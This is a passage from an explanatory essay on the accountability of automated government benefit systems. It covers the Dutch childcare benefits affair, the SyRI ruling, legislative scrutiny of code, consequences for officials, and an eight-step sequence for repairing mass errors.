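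The affair also disrupted legitimate checks. The tax authority halted its intensive supervision of benefits in 2020 and began restarting it in stages only in 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). The government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error. It still pays benefits in advance based on estimated incomes, and in 2024 it made 576,000 demands for repayment of large sums.

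### A system that a court stopped

In February 2020, soon after the Council of State reversed its position, a Dutch court stopped another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before anyone had proved that it had harmed a particular person. SyRI let public bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, debts and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. Councils had used it in a few poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union had challenged the legislation behind it.

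The District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government would not reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

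The parents in the benefits affair had each asked a court to cancel a debt, and the judges considered that debt under the rule as they understood it. The SyRI claimants challenged the government's use of the system at all, so they did not need a victim who had received a letter and kept the evidence. But such a case takes organisations with money and lawyers, and a court that stops a system on privacy grounds does not find or repay the people the system has already harmed. The SyRI ruling also did not affect the childcare model, although the same state was using both.

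### Whether legislatures examine the code

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code*, argue that automated systems in the United Kingdom are not subject to the checks that apply to law. The government has used at least 55 of these systems, and for at least 29 the developer is unknown or undisclosed. Parliament debates a bill in public before it becomes binding, but it does not see a system's code before an agency starts using it, even though the code can affect people in much the same way. Select committees, the groups of members who examine each department, can ask about a system later but have little power to change it.

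Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards doubt that courts make up for gaps in other oversight. During the pandemic, judges ruled on measures that relied on software without examining how the software worked. Even when the government loses, the judgment may settle one claim and leave the wider fault in place. They acknowledge exceptions, including the Horizon litigation and a 2020 ruling on police facial recognition. They propose compulsory impact assessments before a system starts, and algorithmic audits to strengthen the duty of candour, which obliges the government to give the court the relevant facts.

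Their claim looks right for the period before launch, and not only in Britain. Colorado's legislators never saw the 900 incorrect rules in its benefits system, and the Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation with little debate. After launch, the evidence is more mixed. The Dutch committee forced the release of documents that the courts had not obtained, and the Australian Senate passed a bill on the aged care algorithm. In Britain, the National Audit Office has reported on the benefits department's use of machine learning to flag claims, and a parliamentary committee has questioned officials about it. But these inquiries mostly dealt with a system's effects on people, and most came after the harm was done.

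Legislators may also want the harsh result. Dutch politicians demanded tougher action after a benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, and New Zealand's parliament knowingly replaced discretionary powers with duties. More scrutiny of the code would not have changed either decision.

Few members of parliament could find a fault by reading code, and no committee has time to inspect 55 systems line by line. A committee could instead choose the few systems that can stop a person's income and ask the department to run 20 invented claimants through each. If a system stops payments to an invented claimant who is in hospital, a member can ask the minister whether Parliament intended that, even without understanding how the system works.

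### Who faced consequences

Bovens considers an official accountable only if they can face consequences. In the Netherlands, it was mainly politicians who faced them. The state secretary responsible for benefits resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned 13 months later, two months before an election. The prime minister's party won that election, and he stayed in office until 2024. Public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

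In Michigan, the governor's administration moved the head of the unemployment agency to another post in 2017. After Robodebt, Australia found that 12 officials had breached its code of conduct. In South Africa, Twala ordered the ministers and SASSA to pay the claimants' legal costs but did not penalise any individual. Nearly all the money in these cases came from taxpayers.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a Dutch official working as a legal adviser on benefits, warned her superiors in a memo that the tax authority had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation. In October 2026 she answered parliament's questions about renewed delays (Palmen-Schlangen, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat over een artikel in Trouw*).

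Harsher punishment for mistakes could make this worse, because it gives officials a reason to keep quiet. It would be more useful to penalise those who hide a known fault or ignore a written warning, and to protect people who write such warnings. An agency could require its system owner to answer any legal warning in writing within a fixed time, and to send the warning and the answer to the audit office.

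### A sequence for repair

Once an agency has credible evidence of a shared fault, the order in which it acts matters to the people affected. Australia's employment department kept cancelling payments for months while it waited for legal advice, and the Dutch government made people apply and prove their case before it repaid them. A better sequence would be:

1. Stop new penalties of the affected type and stop collecting existing debts on the same day, before the lawyers have finished.
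2. Keep the logs, letters and old versions of the program, since a hurried correction can destroy the evidence of what happened.
3. Restart payments that the fault may have stopped, beginning with people who have no other income.
4. Search the records for everybody affected, then audit a random sample of the people who are not on the list to find out whether it is complete.
5. Correct the decisions and repay the money with interest, without waiting for applications. Tell any court, landlord or other agency that received the wrong information.
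6. Write to each person in plain words about what went wrong and what she will receive. Try a phone call or a visit if the letter comes back or she does not respond.
7. Pay a modest fixed sum for the distress, and offer one further route, with free legal help, to people who lost much more. Let them keep the fixed sum whatever the result.
8. Have an outside body check the repair and publish how many people are still waiting.

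Errors are easiest to repair when they come from a calculation. Australia could recalculate Robodebt debts from its own records and return most of the money without asking people to prove anything. Dutch officials had judged thousands of families separately, often with poor records, so no computer program could produce a reliable list of victims. An agency that records the reason for every adverse decision will find step 4 much easier.

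A finance ministry is most likely to resist the third step. Suppose an agency has stopped 10,000 payments of 200 a week, 1,000 of them wrongly because of a fault. Restarting them all costs 2 million a week, of which 1.8 million goes to people who may not be entitled to it. If the agency can identify 2,000 people whose records resemble the known errors, and this group includes 900 of the 1,000 people wrongly cut off, restarting only the group's payments costs 400,000 a week. The other 100 still have no income, so staff should start looking for them the same day.
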